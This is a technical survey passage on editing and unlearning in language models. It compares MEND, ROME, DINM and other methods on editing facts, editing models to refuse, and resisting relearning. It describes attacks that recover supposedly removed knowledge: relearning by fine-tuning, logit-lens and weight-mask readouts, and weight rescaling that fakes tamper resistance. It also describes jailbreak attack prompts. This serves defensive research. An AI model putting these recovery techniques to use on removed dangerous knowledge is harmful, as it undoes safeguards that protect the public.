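ROME did best, but CounterFact suits its design. ROME ties each edit to the subject's name, so an edit about the Eiffel Tower naturally affects prompts about the tower more than prompts about the Louvre. CounterFact's neighbor prompts are always about different subjects, so they don't test whether other facts about the Eiffel Tower have survived, and ROME can damage those. After an edit that named Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call such a change in what the subject is "essence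 drift" and note that it is hard to measure.

A MEND edit could change the model's output about other subjects without consistently changing its output about the intended one. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model's output gave his expertise as medicine but still described him as discovering the neutron with the physicist Henri Becquerel. It also gave medicine as the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan.

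The paraphrase score has a further weakness as a measure of removal, because it counts an edit as successful whenever the new answer is more probable than the old one. After edits by the standard MEND, the new answer led by an average of 71 points on the edited statement but only 12 points on rewordings. With a lead that small, a model that samples words by probability could still give the old answer fairly often.

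### Reaching implied facts

People can also ask for something that follows from a fact. Mitchell and colleagues noted that their tests didn't cover this, for example whether a model that has learned that Boris Johnson is prime minister also knows that he isn't a private citizen. PropMEND, from Liu and colleagues, does train for such consequences. Its loss for success is the average over $P$ questions about them,

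$$L_e = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\log p_{\tilde{\theta}}(a_i \mid q_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the right answer to question $q_i$.

The improvement from about 8 to 22 percent was measured on RippleEdit, a collection of edits with questions about their consequences. One edit makes Nicholas Carminowe, a member of parliament, a sibling of the musician Prince. The model should then include member of parliament among the professions of Prince's siblings, while still naming his real sister, Tyka Nelson, and his mother. In about a third of the test questions, the answer appears in the edit itself, so the model only has to repeat a name. On the consequence questions in this group, a standard MEND edit raised the score from 11.6 to 64.5 percent, and PropMEND raised it to 75.7. When the answer did not appear in the edit, PropMEND scored 22.4 percent, the same as putting the new fact in the prompt.

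PropMEND also raised accuracy from 27.7 to 35.4 percent on questions whose answers did not appear in the edit and should have stayed the same. An edit that adds a sibling for Prince gives no information about who his mother was, so the edits probably made the model better at this style of question in general. Some of the gain on implied facts may have the same cause. Asking the same questions after an edit made from an unrelated fact could test this.

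Their second test, Controlled RippleEdit, uses 189 well-known people, places and other things, and 38 relations such as a country's currency or capital. Each edit tells a short story about an invented person or company. For example, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, and the model has to name the currency of the country where he was born. Liu and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5 1.5B:

| Correct on implied facts (%) | Both familiar | New entities | New relations | Both new |
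|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| MEND | 12.3 | 9.9 | 11.1 | 10.9 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| PropMEND, larger editor and more training data | 98.5 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 17.8 |
| Fact in the prompt, no edit | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |

The larger editor had 3.4 billion weights instead of 163 million and was trained on 30,000 examples instead of 4,000. It came close to a perfect score on familiar material but gained nothing when both the entities and the relations were new. The base model answered more than half of those questions when the fact was in the prompt, so its ability to work out the consequences can't be the main obstacle. The editor had not learned to produce edits that let the model do so.

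An ablation confirms that the training questions matter most. In a version that edited fewer layers, Liu and colleagues replaced the questions about consequences with rewordings, and the score on familiar material fell from 56.7 to 10.6 percent.

Liu and colleagues tested only single edits and short answers. In a preliminary study, PropMEND tended to make longer answers worse, which would be a serious problem in a chat model.

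#### Inferring a deleted fact

A correction has to update the consequences of the new fact, but a removal also has to account for the facts that imply the deleted one, because the model may be able to infer it from them. Suppose an edit removes the fact that King wrote *The Shining*, but the model still knows that the same person wrote *The Shining* and *Carrie*, and that King wrote *Carrie*. Someone could then recover the deleted fact by asking two questions, even if the edit blocked every direct wording of the original question.

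To prevent this, the edit would have to remove one of the other two facts as well. The editor can do that if the request is to forget King altogether, because such a request covers both facts. But if the request is to forget only who wrote *The Shining*, it doesn't cover *Carrie* or its author, and no editor can keep every other fact and also make the deleted one impossible to infer. Better training can't resolve this conflict, so whoever makes the request has to decide which of the supporting facts the model should lose.

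PropMEND's training method could help with the technical part. Developers could expand the removal loss to include questions that lead back to the deleted fact in two steps, as well as the rewordings. They would also need to include questions about the facts to keep, because otherwise the editor could most easily reduce the loss by damaging everything connected with the subject.

### Editing a model to refuse

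The boundary is even harder to draw for a behavior, since harmful requests don't share a subject. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested MEND on this problem in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, using a benchmark called SafeEdit. They left out ROME and MEMIT, which need a named subject to find where to edit.

SafeEdit combines 540 harmful questions from nine categories with 48 attack prompts, which surround a question with text meant to keep a model from refusing. Each edit uses one question in one attack prompt, with a refusal as the target response. Wang and colleagues then tested the edited model on the question alone, in a different attack prompt, on a different question in the same attack prompt, and on a new combination of both. A classifier judged whether each response was safe. The edits target a behavior directly, but they suppress it by adding refusals,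 and the test doesn't measure what remains in the weights.

The main competitor to MEND was Wang and colleagues' own method, DINM. It finds the layer where the model's internal activity differs most between a safe and an unsafe response. It then fine-tunes one matrix in that layer for a few steps on the refusal, with a penalty for changing the response to an ordinary request. The last column of the table gives accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions:

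| Safe responses (%) | Edited input | New question, same attack | Same question, new attack | Both new | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, unedited | 44.4 | 46.6 | 22.0 | 21.2 | 55.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 97.7 | 96.5 | 47.5 | 38.8 | 55.7 |
| MEND | 92.9 | 89.0 | 42.9 | 30.9 | 55.3 |
| DINM | 96.0 | 96.6 | 77.3 | 77.5 | 53.4 |
| Mistral 7B, unedited | 41.3 | 43.3 | 47.2 | 48.7 | 51.2 |
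| Fine-tuning | 69.9 | 59.9 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 56.3 |
| MEND | 88.7 | 81.0 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 54.8 |
| DINM | 95.4 | 99.6 | 95.0 | 93.6 | 47.5 |

MEND's edits carried over well to new questions in the same attack prompt, but much less well to the same question in a new attack prompt. The edits seem to have tied the refusal mostly to the wording of the attack. When both the question and the attack prompt were new, MEND raised the share of safe responses by only 8 to 10 points. Across the four kinds of unseen input, MEND averaged 62.5 percent on Llama, below fine-tuning's 68.1, and 66.1 percent on Mistral, above fine-tuning's 54.3. The published averages for fine-tuning are higher, at 74.0 and 57.4, because they also include the score on the edited input.

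Part of DINM's lead comes from an instruction that the method adds to the end of every user message, asking the model to answer correctly if the request is reasonable. Without the edit, this instruction raised the share of safe responses to new combinations to 55.3 percent on Llama and 74.8 percent on Mistral. DINM without the instruction scored 52.2 and 60.6 percent. If Wang and colleagues ran MEND without the instruction, these last scores are the fairer ones to compare, and DINM's lead over MEND shrinks from 47 to 21 points on Llama and from 37 to 4 on Mistral.

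Wang and colleagues also suggest that DINM partly erases the source of harmful responses, whereas ordinary safety training only bypasses it. On Mistral, the toxicity of the edited matrix, as measured by a probe, fell by 2.72 percent, while the information flowing into the matrix stayed the same. That inflow could not have changed, because DINM edits nothing before the matrix. The drop in toxicity is also too small to be good evidence of erasure, and Wang and colleagues call their explanation hypothetical.

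#### What the general ability scores missed

MEND's edits didn't lower TriviaQA accuracy, and DINM's lowered it by 2 to 4 points. Wang and colleagues call the effect of editing on general abilities relatively minor, although they found that edited models sometimes refused harmless questions, such as which city hosts the International Criminal Court.

Later tests found far more damage. In *Adaptive Detoxification*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) repeated the benchmark on three chat models, including Llama 3 8B, and added harmless instructions. They scored how similar the replies to these instructions were before and after the edit, out of 100. On Llama 3, DINM produced safe responses to 99.4 percent of unseen harmful inputs and reduced TriviaQA accuracy only from 64.8 to 63.0 percent. But it scored only 3.9 on the harmless instructions, compared with 64.7 for fine-tuning, and the fluency of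 its replies to them fell from 7.9 to 1.2. The edited model could still answer trivia questions but was almost useless for ordinary requests. On Mistral, DINM scored 66.2 on the harmless instructions, so the damage depends heavily on the model.

Lu and colleagues' method, ToxEdit, avoided most of this damage by editing a copy of one matrix and using a classifier on the model's internal activity to send only harmful prompts through the copy. It scored 95.4 on the harmless instructions with the classifier but 6.7 without it, so the edit itself was hardly more selective than DINM's. The original matrix also remains in the model, where anyone who can disable this routing can still use it.

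Some of the apparent safety also comes from broken output. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026), models edited with DINM gave few unsafe responses, but many of their replies kept repeating the same word, which an automatic safety classifier counts as safe. Stronger edits led to fewer unsafe responses but more repetition. The study, which included models as recent as Qwen3 8B, also found that edits worked less well when they targeted several unsafe behaviors at once.

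Neither of these newer studies tested MEND. Dong and colleagues left it out partly because its editor would have needed a lot of training data in several languages. MEND's results on SafeEdit therefore come only from Llama 2 and the first Mistral 7B, and they may also include some broken replies. The fluency of its responses to harmful prompts fell from 6.7 to 5.8 on Llama 2 and from 5.3 to 4.4 on Mistral.

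### What a removal test should measure

Averages over rewordings overstate how thoroughly an edit removes a fact, because a user needs only one wording that recovers it. The retrained MEND's edits held for 97 percent of rewordings on CounterFact. At that rate, if failures were independent, at least one of ten rewordings would bring back the old answer in $1 - 0.97^{10}$, or 26 percent, of cases. Failures probably cluster on the same facts, which would lower this figure. A removal test should count a fact as remaining if any probe recovers it. The probes should include reversed questions, two-step inferences, and wordings absent from the editor's training. UnHype's synonym tests did not always meet this last condition.

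A locality test should score neighbors at different distances separately and compare each score with the unedited model's. For a request to forget King, the closest neighbors would be other facts about *The Shining*, such as who plays Jack Torrance, followed by other horror writers, other novelists and random subjects. For a harmful behavior, the neighbors would include harmless requests that sound similar, such as Lu and colleagues' question about how to aim a slingshot better. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) uses a stricter version of the CounterFact test that places the edited statement before the neighbor prompt: "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in". A removal test could similarly mention King before asking about another novelist, to check whether the refusal spreads within a conversation.

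The test should let the model write freely and sort its replies into correct answers, refusals, wrong answers and gibberish, so that a broken model isn't mistaken for a safe one. It should also report results for familiar and unfamiliar requests separately, as Liu and colleagues did. Their larger editor's scores ranged from 98.5 to 17.8 percent, so an average would be little help in predicting how it would handle the next request.

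Finally, a fair comparison has to take the strength of the edits into account. Multiplying a weight edit by a number $c$ gives

$$\tilde{W}_c = W + c\,\Delta W,$$

where $c = 0$ restores the original model and $c = 1$ is the editor's own choice. Testing several values of $c$ traces a curve of reach against damage to close neighbors. Two editors can then be compared at the same level of damage. On CounterFact, this would reveal whether training on matching requests had made MEND worse at telling neighbors apart, or had mainly made its edits too strong.

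## Whether removal survives fine-tuning and relearning

Developers often keep training a model after editing it, and anyone who downloads the weights can do the same. This further training may undo an edit that worked at first. Researchers check for this by fine-tuning the model on an unrelated task, retraining it on some of the forgotten material, or looking for the information inside it.

Fine-tuning, retraining and inspection can each show that an edit failed to remove knowledge from a model, but none can prove that it succeeded. Suppose an edit makes a model forget Stephen King, and a company then fine-tunes the model to sort customer complaints. If the model names King as the author of *The Shining* again, the edit must have only suppressed the fact. If it doesn't, that is weak evidence of removal, because nothing in the complaints would have helped restore the fact. Retraining is a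 stronger test. An attacker teaches the model about some of King's books and then asks about others, and correct answers about the others are good evidence that those facts were still in the weights. Inspection needs no training, because the researcher tries to read the old answer from the model's internal activity. If that fails, the method of reading may have been too weak.

### After ordinary fine-tuning

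The most direct evidence on whether an editor network's edits survive fine-tuning comes from *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* by Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026). They edited models with MEND, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, fine-tuned them on commonsense reasoning or on questions that combine several facts, and checked whether the edits still worked. The study covers 254 combinations of model, editor, data and training method. The paper reports MEND results only for fine-tuning with DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately.

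| Successful zsRE edits before → after DoRA, 1,000 edits (%) | MEND | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 66.6 → 48.9 | 77.9 → 45.2 | 93.1 → 55.1 |
| GPT-J | 68.3 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 85.3 | 99.3 → 81.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 71.2 → 53.0 | 51.4 → 46.0 | 93.2 → 51.5 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, MEND's success rate fell from 82.2 to 63.4 percent. No editor was the most durable on every model. MEND lost the smallest share of its edits on GPT-2 XL and the largest on GPT-J.

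MEND's losses are oddly uniform, staying between 17.4 and 18.7 percentage points across four models and with either 1,000 or 10,000 edits. MEMIT's losses after DoRA, by comparison, range from less than 1 point to 42. Cheng and colleagues don't explain why MEND's losses vary so little.

MEND's CounterFact scores were all below 1 percent before fine-tuning, too low to show any decay afterward. An edit counts as successful on CounterFact if the new answer is more probable than the old one. In the same study, the unedited Llama 2 already met that condition for 20 percent of a sample of facts. MEND's score on that model was about 0.5 percent, worse than making no edits, which suggests a different scoring rule or a faulty run.

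Some of the paper's other figures conflict. After 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J, fine-tuning with DoRA reduced the edits' success rate by 66 points, yet the paper also reports that no successful edits stopped working. Small differences between editors therefore mean little, but the general finding that fine-tuning erodes edits doesn't depend on any one number.

#### Edited facts and pretrained facts

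Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested MALMEN, the editor network for large batches, alongside ROME and fine-tuning of a single layer. They chose 50 CounterFact facts that the model confidently knew, so every edit had to override real knowledge. They also removed any fine-tuning text that shared a content word with the test prompts. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests, Llama 3 8B still gave these shares of the answers:

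| Answers retained (%) | ROME | Fine-tuning one layer | MALMEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited facts | 37.4 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| Pretrained facts | 82.4 | 83.1 | 81.7 |

Fine-tuning destroyed 18.5 percent of MALMEN's edits, all of which had worked at first, but hardly any of the pretrained facts the model still knew. Edits and pretrained facts look equally durable after fine-tuning only because the model had already lost about a fifth of the pretrained facts when Wen and Zhang edited it. On GPT-2 XL, MALMEN's edits also lasted well through training on web text, film reviews and instructions. They did worse when the new training data consisted of short factual statements, the one case in which ROME's edits lasted best.

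MALMEN's advantage may come partly from where it edits. On Llama 3, it changed the last six of 32 layers, while ROME changed layer 6. Wen and Zhang showed that location matters by fine-tuning only some layers of GPT-2 XL. Edits by ROME or by fine-tuning in the first layer lasted as well as pretrained facts when later training changed only layers after the 40th of 48. When they trained only five adjacent layers, edits in layer 10 degraded most if layer 10 was in the middle of the five.

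Cheng and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict this, but they may have mixed up two models. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, they give a success rate of 90.6 percent when fine-tuning changed all layers, 60.3 percent when it changed only the unedited layers, and 57.8 percent when it changed only the edited ones. They conclude that training fewer layers removes more edits. But their main results give the same 90.6 percent for GPT-2 XL after DoRA, and 56.9 percent for Llama 2. The all-layer figures for 100 edits also match those for GPT-2 XL. If the correct all-layer figure for Llama 2 is 56.9 percent, training all layers removed the most edits and there is no contradiction.

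Freezing the edited layers can help a company preserve its edits through later training, but it doesn't protect a model with public weights, because attackers can choose which layers to train.

#### Does the old answer return?

An edit can decay without the old fact coming back. Cheng and colleagues gave three examples of lost edits but did not measure how often the old answer returned. One edit had changed the engraver Laurent Cars's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, and the fine-tuned model answered "London". Another had changed the country of an Indian television series to Poland, and the model answered India again. In the third example, about a biological family, the model gave a new wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues observed that models often answered with a common word of the same type.

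Their CounterFact scores give partial evidence of whether removal by direct editing survives fine-tuning, since an edit counts as failed when the new answer is not more probable than the old one. After 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, LoRA training raised the share of failed edits from 13 to 62 percent. The paper has no usable figure of this kind for MEND.

Wen and Zhang tracked what replaced a lost edit, using ROME on GPT-2 XL. The original model gave Microsoft as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 with a probability of 26 percent. ROME changed the answer to Apple, with a probability of 99 percent. After two passes of fine-tuning on unrelated web text, the model's leading answers were Intel, Nokia and Google rather than Microsoft. Averaged over the 50 edits, the probability of a related term rose while that of the original answer stayed low. They write that the original answer was also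 unlikely to return with their other editing methods, but their published curves cover only ROME.

Their experiment supports only the claim that unrelated training doesn't restore the old answer as the model's most likely output. This is weaker than their conclusion that ROME erases the previous knowledge well. Studies that look inside edited models have found much more of the old knowledge remaining.

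### Looking inside the model

The early work by Patil and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to recover deleted facts. A language model normally converts only its final layer's activity into probabilities for the next word, but the same conversion works on earlier layers. The old answer can appear among the likely words at those layers even if the final layer suppresses it. With 20 guesses per fact, this attack recovered up to 38 percent of the facts that direct editing had supposedly deleted.

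Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, went further and undid the edits. They used 3,000 edits with known old answers to train a mask that sets some of the weights in an edited matrix to zero, then applied it to edits not used in training. On GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, the mask removed between 4.5 and 15.3 percent of the matrix's weights and made the old answer more probable than the new one for 68 to 82 percent of the unseen ROME edits and 70 to 78 percent of the unseen MEMIT edits. The mask was the same for every fact, so the old answers can't have come from it, and the models must still have contained them.

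According to Holmov and colleagues, this happens because an edit adds an unusually strong signal that later layers attend too strongly to, so the original fact never reaches the output. This would also explain how changing one layer can override a fact that a model stores in several places.

MEND's edits leave the layers before the edited ones unchanged, and Wen and Zhang's MALMEN edits changed none of the first 26 layers of Llama 3. An attacker can still read from those layers whatever they could read before the edit, so the durability of MALMEN's edits is not evidence that it removed the old facts.

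#### When internal differences mislead

A difference between an edited model and a retrained one doesn't have to be leftover knowledge, however. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, made image classifiers forget one class and compared their internal activity with that of ten models retrained without it. They used a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. They then fine-tuned each classifier on five images of the forgotten class and counted the passes until it recognized at least 90 percent of test images from that class:

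| | Accuracy on forgotten class (%) | Similarity to retrained models | Passes until recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained models | 0 | 0.80 | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) |
| SSD | 0 | 0.60 | 25–35 (3 of 3 runs) |
| POUR-D | 0.02 | 0.63 | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) |
| Amnesiac | 0 | 0.09 | no recovery in 3 runs |

All three unlearning methods had forgotten the class almost perfectly, judging by their outputs. SSD and POUR-D still recovered it sooner than the retrained models did, which suggests that they had kept something useful. The similarity score is a poor guide to how much a model has kept. Amnesiac was by far the least similar to the retrained models and never recovered the class, while POUR-D was slightly more similar than SSD and recovered it faster. The ranking is uncertain because each method had only three runs, but the results show why researchers need a relearning test as well as an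 internal comparison.

### Retraining on part of what was forgotten

*BLADE* (2026) tested its own unlearning method by fine-tuning on the whole forget set, which weakened the unlearning, as one would expect with any method. A better test splits the forgotten facts into two groups with as little overlap in content as possible. The model unlearns both groups, the attacker trains it on one, and the researcher tests it on the other.

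Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran the split test on Llama 3.1 8B with multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks, giving the attacker 80 percent of the forget set. Guessing would score about 25 percent, and the original model scored 57.6. The last column is a test of general knowledge called MMLU, on which the original model scored 65.1:

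| Correct answers (%) | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

MLP Breaking, like RMU, disrupts the model's internal activity on the forget set. After either method, the model seemed to know almost nothing about that material, but relearning restored nearly all of its original score. With the best combination, relearning recovered less than 6 points, and the model's general knowledge was barely affected.

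CIR and MCU both steer unlearning away from the directions in which the model's internal activity varies most. Many different texts share these dominant directions, so an attacker who trains on a few facts also reverses the changes that hid the others. In a simplified model of the process, Xiao and colleagues estimate the share of a change that $T$ steps of relearning undo as

$$1 - e^{-c\sigma^2T},$$

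where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of activity in that direction and $c$ is a constant. If an attack undoes 90 percent of the change in one direction, it undoes only 2.3 percent in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. MCU, their own contribution, did almost nothing for RMU without CIR, so most of the gain in the table comes from CIR.

The choice of optimizer also matters. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) found that unlearning resisted relearning better when the optimizer updated each weight matrix as a whole rather than each weight separately. When this kind of optimizer was used with NPO, the model stayed close to one never trained on the forgotten data, although the attacker had only a tenth of that data.

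#### Simulating the attacker

MUDMAN (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*) includes relearning in the unlearning process. It trains a copy of the model, called the adversary, on the forget set. At each step, it computes the gradient that would make the adversary forget and applies it to the main model. From time to time, it replaces the adversary with a fresh copy of the main model.

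Sondej and colleagues suggest a reason why this helps, but don't test it directly. Ordinary unlearning switches off the parts of the network that produce the unwanted behavior. The gradient no longer passes through these inactive parts, so further unlearning can't change them. Relearning switches them back on in the adversary, so the gradient passes through them again.

MUDMAN also rescales the unlearning gradient to a constant length and filters it weight by weight. Let $g_u$ be the unlearning gradient for one weight and $g_r$ the gradient for preserving other behavior. The update uses

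$$g = \begin{cases} g_u & \text{if } g_u \text{ and } g_r \text{ have the same sign,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

It therefore changes a weight only if the change should also help, or at least not harm, the behavior worth keeping.

MUDMAN outperformed TAR, an earlier method that also simulates relearning, by 40 percent. The filter accounts for most of that lead, and simulated relearning made a smaller and less consistent difference. The comparison left out TAR's initial step, which adds noise to the model's internal activity. The largest model tested had only about a billion weights. The researchers also tuned each method against the same fixed attack they used to score it, so a different attack might be more effective. They did not run the split test, which they acknowledge could show whether MUDMAN removes knowledge or only makes it harder to recover.

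#### Starting again from the outputs

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it to test whether matching a clean model's behavior is enough for removal to survive fine-tuning. They trained a small model on English and Korean text and a clean model on English alone. They then trained the first model to imitate the clean one on both languages until their outputs were almost identical. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the first model learned it much faster. A student that started from random weights and imitated the same clean model learned Korean about as slowly as the clean model did. They found the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division.

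An editor trained to match the outputs of a model that never learned a fact could reduce its loss to zero and still leave the fact easy to relearn. This is a serious problem because the starting weights affect how easily a fact can be relearned, and an editor network always starts from weights that contain the fact.

Since distilling into a completely new model is expensive, Lee and colleagues also developed UNDO, which only partly destroys the old weights. It first suppresses the unwanted ability with ordinary unlearning, giving weights $\theta_s$, and then mixes in random noise $N$:

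$$\theta_{\text{noised}} = (1-\alpha)\theta_s + \alpha\beta N.$$

The damaged model then learns to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs. A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of the old weights, so relearning is slower but repair takes more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on filtered data while using 60 to 80 percent of the computation.

The results were weaker on Gemma 2 2B with questions about dangerous biology and cyberattacks. UNDO made relearning harder, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88 percent, and other methods balanced resistance and general ability about as well. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained too little after adding noise, since they used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original pretraining.

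An editor network could supply the suppressed teacher for UNDO. A company could apply a batch of deletion requests with the editor and then distill once for all of them. The editor would save little compute, though, because almost all of the compute goes to distillation.

### How much resistance is enough

A removal method can look robust because it was tested with too little retraining. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) tested a model after merging the unlearning adapter into its weights. The unwanted behavior appeared in about 3 percent of new test cases after the model was retrained on ten examples of it, and in 88 percent after 25 examples.

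The attack's settings matter as much as its length. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), one common optimizer recovered nothing from any of the unlearned models, and another ruined every model it trained. Neither result is evidence for or against robustness. R2F's relearning test probably has the same flaw.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods withstand at most several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning in independent tests. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods, and that people can also put removed knowledge back through the prompt.

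Nor does slow relearning prove that knowledge is gone. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, show that two models with identical outputs can learn at different speeds. Suppose part of a model multiplies two weights, $q$ and $k$, and only the product affects the output. If the loss changes at rate $g$ as the product changes, a small gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the product by about

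$$-\eta g\,(q^2 + k^2).$$

With $q = k = 1$, the bracket equals 2. With $q = 8$ and $k = 1/8$, the product is still 1, but the bracket is about 64, so the same step moves the product about 32 times as far.

Attention layers contain pairs of matrices that can be rescaled in the same way. Rosati and colleagues tried this on two models with 6.9 billion weights, one of which had trained on data filtered to exclude dangerous biology. Before rescaling, the unfiltered model needed 125 updates to reach 60 percent accuracy on the attacker's questions, and the filtered one needed 150. After rescaling, the unfiltered model needed 225, although nothing had been removed from it. A different rescaling reduced the filtered model's count to 125. An attacker can apply such a rescaling in one quick pass over the weights, so a defense that depends on slow learning may be easy to undo. Recovery in the split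 test is still good evidence that knowledge survived, but how convincing a lack of recovery is depends on the range of attacks tried.

### Could an editor learn to resist relearning?

Nobody appears to have trained an editor network with simulated relearning. None of the training losses Li and colleagues describe for existing editor networks simulates an attacker. The closest is RLEdit's check that earlier edits survive more editing, which doesn't test whether an attacker can reverse them.

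The mathematics is straightforward. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) trains image generators with a loss that it evaluates after a simulated fine-tuning step, and the same idea would work in an editor's training. Let $\theta_e$ be the edited weights and $L_{\text{attack}}$ the attacker's loss. One step of relearning gives

$$\theta_a = \theta_e - \tau\nabla L_{\text{attack}}(\theta_e),$$

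where $\tau$ is the attacker's step size. The editor's training would then minimize

$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta_e) + c_{\text{loc}}L_{\text{loc}}(\theta_e) + c_{\text{re}}L_{\text{forget}}(\theta_a).$$

The last term is high if the old answers return after the attack. Liu and colleagues showed with PropMEND that changing what this outer loss measures can greatly change an editor's behavior.

The attack and the final check would need to use different facts. If the attacker trained the model on the fact that Stephen King wrote *The Shining*, and the loss penalized the model for recalling it afterward, the editor would have to make that fact impossible to learn. A sensible training example would include several facts about one person, with some used in the attack and the others in the check.

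The time and memory required depend on how exactly the optimizer tracks the edit's effect through the attack. The exact gradient requires the second derivatives that MEND avoids. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that *Meta-Unlearning*, which uses such derivatives, needs about two hours and more than 40 gigabytes of graphics memory. The paper's own method, which doesn't simulate an attack, needs about six minutes and 12 gigabytes.

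MUDMAN avoids second derivatives by computing the gradient on the attacked model and applying it unchanged to the original. An editor could be trained the same way. A MEND training step runs the base model forward and backward about three times, once each for the request, the rewording and the unrelated input. Ten steps of simulated relearning and a final check would add 11 more runs, so training would take nearly five times as much compute. If the simulated attacker trained only a LoRA adapter, the extra memory would be modest. The developer would do this training once, and later edits would take no more compute than before, whereas MUDMAN has to simulate an attacker again for every new forget set.

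It is less certain whether the editor could succeed. It would probably need to edit many more layers than MEND does. It might also learn to slow down the simulated attack without removing anything, much as Rosati and colleagues did by rescaling. Varying the attacker's optimizer, step size and trainable layers during training would make such shortcuts harder to learn. Testing the finished editor against attacks it was not trained on would show whether it had learned one anyway.

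## How editor networks compare with gradient-based unlearning and direct editing

Few experiments compare editor networks with the alternatives for removing capabilities. R2F caused more forgetting than full-gradient training in its developers' tests, but the developers did not compare it with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit. The recent studies that use direct editing for unlearning do not include editor networks. The main evidence for MEND is a 2023 test on film reviews.

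### MEND on film reviews

Chen and Yang (2023), in *Unlearn What You Want to Forget*, fine-tuned two T5 models on 20,000 film reviews to classify them as positive or negative. They then tried to make the models forget reviews that mentioned certain actors, directors or films. MEND's edit target was the reversed label, so the edited model should call a positive review negative.

They compared MEND with retraining and with gradient reversal, a version of gradient difference. Their own method inserts small unlearning layers after the model's MLPs and trains only those. The training rewards agreement with the original model on retained reviews and disagreement on forgotten ones. The table shows the results for forgetting 0.5 percent of the data, or about 100 reviews:

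| Correct labels (%) | Forgotten reviews | Retained reviews | New reviews | Update time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base, retrained | 92.5 | 100 | 92.8 | 6,685 |
| T5-base, gradient reversal | 68.6 | 97.3 | 92.0 | 4,400 |
| T5-base, unlearning layers | 65.7 | 100 | 93.0 | 1,200 |
| T5-base, MEND | 73.5 | 98.5 | 92.2 | 34 |
| T5-3B, retrained | 94.8 | 100 | 96.6 | 26,855 |
| T5-3B, gradient reversal | 78.9 | 96.5 | 93.3 | 21,826 |
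| T5-3B, unlearning layers | 70.2 | 100 | 96.5 | 9,240 |
| T5-3B, MEND | 89.5 | 95.8 | 93.0 | 4,980 |

Chen and Yang count lower accuracy on the forgotten reviews as better forgetting, so they rank their own layers first. But the retrained T5-base model labeled 92.5 percent of those reviews correctly without having seen them, about the same as for any new review. By that standard, all three unlearning methods lowered accuracy too much, and MEND came closest to the retrained model. Unusually low accuracy on reviews of one director's films could reveal whose reviews the company had removed.

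MEND's results came close to those of retraining mainly because most of its edits failed. The original model labeled every forgotten review correctly, so accuracy would have fallen to zero if all the edits had worked. Accuracy on T5-base was instead 73.5 percent, so MEND reversed only 26.5 percent of the labels there and only 10.5 percent on T5-3B.

MEND did better in another test, in which Chen and Yang changed the labels of 10 percent of the training reviews at random and then tried to remove the influence of these errors. The original model reproduced 91.2 percent of the wrong labels, the retrained model 12.6 percent and the model edited with MEND 16.8 percent. Gradient reversal reduced the figure to 9.0 percent and the unlearning layers to 5.0 percent. When the same number of reviews had correct labels, MEND reversed only 24 percent of them, so its edits mostly worked when the reversed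 label agreed with what the model had learned from other reviews.

MEND's speed advantage also depended on the model. On T5-base, it took 328 seconds to forget 10 percent of the reviews, compared with 1,828 seconds for the unlearning layers. On T5-3B, it was slower than the layers, taking 12,072 seconds compared with 10,460. For the smaller forget set, MEND took almost 150 times as long on T5-3B as on T5-base, although the model is only about 14 times as large. Chen and Yang don't say whether their times include training the editor. If they do, that might explain part of the increase.

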